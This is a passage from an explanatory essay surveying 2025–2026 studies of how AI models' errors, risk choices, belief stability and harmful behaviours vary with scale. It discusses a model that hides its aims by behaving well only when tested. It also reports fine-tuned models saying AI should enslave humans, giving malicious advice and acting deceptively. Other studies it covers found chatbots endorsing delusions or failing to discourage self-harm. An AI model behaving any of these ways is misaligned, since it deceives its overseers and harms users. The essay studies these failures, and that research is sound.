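Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post, which he called sloppy, but defended the paper. He pointed out that more intelligent systems had more incoherent errors in two of its three main comparisons of size or intelligence. This is true, but those two are the bowl-shaped surface and the survey. The third, which is the only one with ordinary language models, had mixed results, so RobertM's argument is stronger on this point.

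Sohl-Dickstein replied that the model with tiny bias would be safer, because any unintended goal it pursued would differ between copies and over time. His argument is reasonable if errors are rare and small, but less reassuring if a single inconsistent action can do great harm, as in an industrial accident.

They also disagreed about a model that deliberately hides its aims. RobertM said the paper ruled out such models by assumption. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, which is bias. But the method can only divide up errors that occur during the test, so if the model behaves well whenever it is tested, measuring its error-incoherence won't reveal the hidden aims.

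In a reply in the same discussion, another co-author conceded more and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The co-author distinguished the measure from two others that people might call coherence: how few errors a model makes, and whether its errors within one attempt are consistent with each other. The abstract in the conference listing for *The Hot Mess of AI* uses the term "incoherence", and the current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence". Another critic argues in *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* that the measure still combines failures with different causes and remedies.

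Hägele and colleagues make an exception to their forecast for models trained on a badly chosen objective. They expect the resulting bias to dominate as capability grows, because a better model pursues that objective more accurately. They think their tasks had no serious flaw of this kind, so their results don't apply to cases such as the boat that circled for points, where the agent failed in the same way lap after lap.

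### Steadier answers to the same gamble

Other studies from 2026 measured different things, and their results at first seem to conflict. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure payment and a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They varied the sure payment from 5 to 15 tokens and put each choice to the model 50 times. They used the answers to estimate the sure payment at which the model was indifferent between the two options. A model that maximises its expected winnings should switch from the gamble to the sure payment at about 10 tokens.

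Mikaelson and colleagues tested 15 OpenAI models from five generations, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, in three sizes. With a few exceptions, newer models varied less when they repeated the same choice about a gamble, and they were less affected by the order of the options or the format of the answer. Larger models were also steadier than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that newer models more often calculate the gamble's expected value, which stays the same however the question is worded. Older models also moved closer to the expected value when the researchers let them write out their reasoning.

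This resembles Arbital's exception for simple games. The gamble has a standard answer that people can work out, so a model becomes easier to predict as it gets better at the task. We shouldn't expect the same on tasks where nobody knows the best answer.

Claude Opus 5 did not fit the pattern. Its switching point had a standard deviation of 0.312 tokens over repeated runs, while those of GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were all below 0.04. The paper calls Opus 5 the more stable model, which seems backwards, since a larger deviation means less stability. Opus 5 was also more cautious than the others and more responsive to context. Mikaelson and colleagues take its behaviour as a sign that greater scale doesn't inevitably make models indifferent to risk.

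Models that answered one question consistently didn't always answer related ones similarly. When the researchers raised the gamble's average payoff from $10 to $10 million, two less capable models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, hardly changed their attitude to risk, but four frontier models became more cautious. Opus 5 would give up about 5% of the average payoff for certainty at $10, and about 15% at $10 million. Someone who had tested it only on small sums would expect it to accept about $9.5 million in place of the large gamble, but it would accept about $8.5 million. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly identical answers to repeated small gambles, yet the share it would give up also rose, from about zero to 8%.

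Users may want an agent to be more cautious with larger sums, as people are. But this means a tester can't predict a frontier model's choices about large sums from an experiment with small ones, however many times they repeat it. The gambles were also hypothetical and always had even odds, so they may not show what an agent would do with real money.

### Errors that multiply within an answer

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how factual errors build up in a long answer. Chakrabarti tested 11 models from three families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and estimated the share of unsupported claims at the start and end of their answers. Larger models started more accurate, but their accuracy fell faster as the answer went on. The table gives results for four Qwen3 models on LongFact++, one of the three tests used. The last two columns can be calculated from the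 first two.

| Parameters | Unsupported at the start | Relative increase | Unsupported at the end | Increase in percentage points |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 72% | 9 |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 57% | 19 |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 42% | 20 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28% | 17 |

The relative increase in errors makes the trend look worse than it is. That increase triples between 1.7 billion and 32 billion parameters, but the increase in percentage points hardly changes. The smallest model also has less room to get worse, because most of its claims are wrong to begin with. The largest model is more accurate at the end of its answers than the two smallest are at the start.

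On another test, FActScore, the decline does steepen with size. Chakrabarti's headline figure, a 39-fold growth in the relative increase, comes from this test. In percentage points, the increase grows about sixfold, from about 5 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model to about 32 for the largest. A reader who checks only the opening of a large model's answer could therefore be badly misled about the rest.

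Chakrabarti attributes the decline to a feedback loop within a single answer. Once a model has written an unsupported claim, that claim becomes part of the text from which it predicts what comes next. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. At 8 billion parameters, the ratio was 1.71. To test this explanation, he used a stronger model to steer the weaker one away from words on which the two disagreed unusually strongly. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%.

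He also split a model's disagreement with the stronger model into a squared average and a spread. Both shrank as models got larger, but the squared average shrank faster, so the spread's share of the disagreement rose from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion. The worked example for error-incoherence uses the same arithmetic, but takes the spread over repeated answers rather than over the words a model might choose next.

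### Where size made no consistent difference

A model may give the right answer and then abandon it as the conversation continues. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) studied this in 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They trained a separate program to estimate, from a model's internal activity, whether the model treats a statement as true, false or neither. They paired each statement the model accepts with the other statements it doesn't reject, and measured a belief's stability as the share of those pairings in which the model's support for it stays above a threshold.

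For example, a model might accept that Oslo is in Norway without ruling out that it is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo would then be more fragile than its belief that Paris is in France, even if it gave both the same probability. Beliefs about the locations of cities were more stable than those about medicines or the meanings of words. Some of the smallest models had less stable beliefs than larger ones in the same family, but neither the number of parameters nor the number of layers had a consistent effect across subjects.

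Dies and colleagues checked the measure against behaviour by having a simulated user disagree with each model three times. Beliefs that scored as less stable shifted more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the effect was clearly distinguishable from zero in only 11. The measure probably captures something real, but it is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect of model size.

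In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) had newer models write the next reply in 589 stretches of conversation from 18 people who had suffered delusions or other psychological harm while using chatbots. They counted 16 kinds of behaviour, including endorsing a delusion. Neither a model's size, nor its release date, nor whether it reasoned before answering reliably predicted the results. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour in 15.6% of replies, compared with 11.2% for its mini version and 18.0% for the still smaller nano. In the Gemini 2.5 family, the rate was 64.1% for the large Pro model and 56.0% for Flash-Lite.

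The length of the conversation had a larger effect on some behaviours. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, which rose to 41.1% after Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages. A developer who tested only short conversations would have underestimated the problem. The researchers collected one reply per model at each point, so their study doesn't measure how much a model's behaviour varies between attempts.

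These results are compatible because a model can be steadier in one respect and less steady in another. For example, it can make the same choice in a simple gamble almost every time and still lose accuracy over a long answer. In three of the studies, the length of the reasoning, answer or conversation is a more consistent warning sign than model size.

### Narrow training with broad effects

All these studies tested models without training them further. Developers and users often do train existing models further, and a small amount of training can change a model's behaviour in areas nobody thought to check. Jan Betley and colleagues showed this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. None of the examples concerned politics, ethics or AI.

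The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a set of open-ended questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers had picked those questions partly because they brought out the behaviour, and the rate was much lower on a wider set chosen in advance. Even at 20%, a tester who asked only one question would probably miss the change.

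In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the assistant supplied the same code. That model did not become broadly misaligned, so the code alone was not responsible for the first model's misalignment. The first model most likely learned something general about the sort of assistant that would secretly give people dangerous code.

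The role of model size is unclear. Among the OpenAI models in the study, GPT-4o showed the strongest effect, GPT-3.5 Turbo a weaker one, and GPT-4o mini almost none. But in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues used other training data, such as bad medical advice, to produce the same kind of broad change in a model with only half a billion parameters. Developers therefore can't assume that a small model is safe from it.

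Turner and colleagues also report that experts surveyed before Betley's results were published found them highly unexpected. This is better evidence of surprise than most of the anecdotes about evolved programs, and it comes close to the stricter test that Ronald and colleagues mention, in which expectations are recorded in advance.
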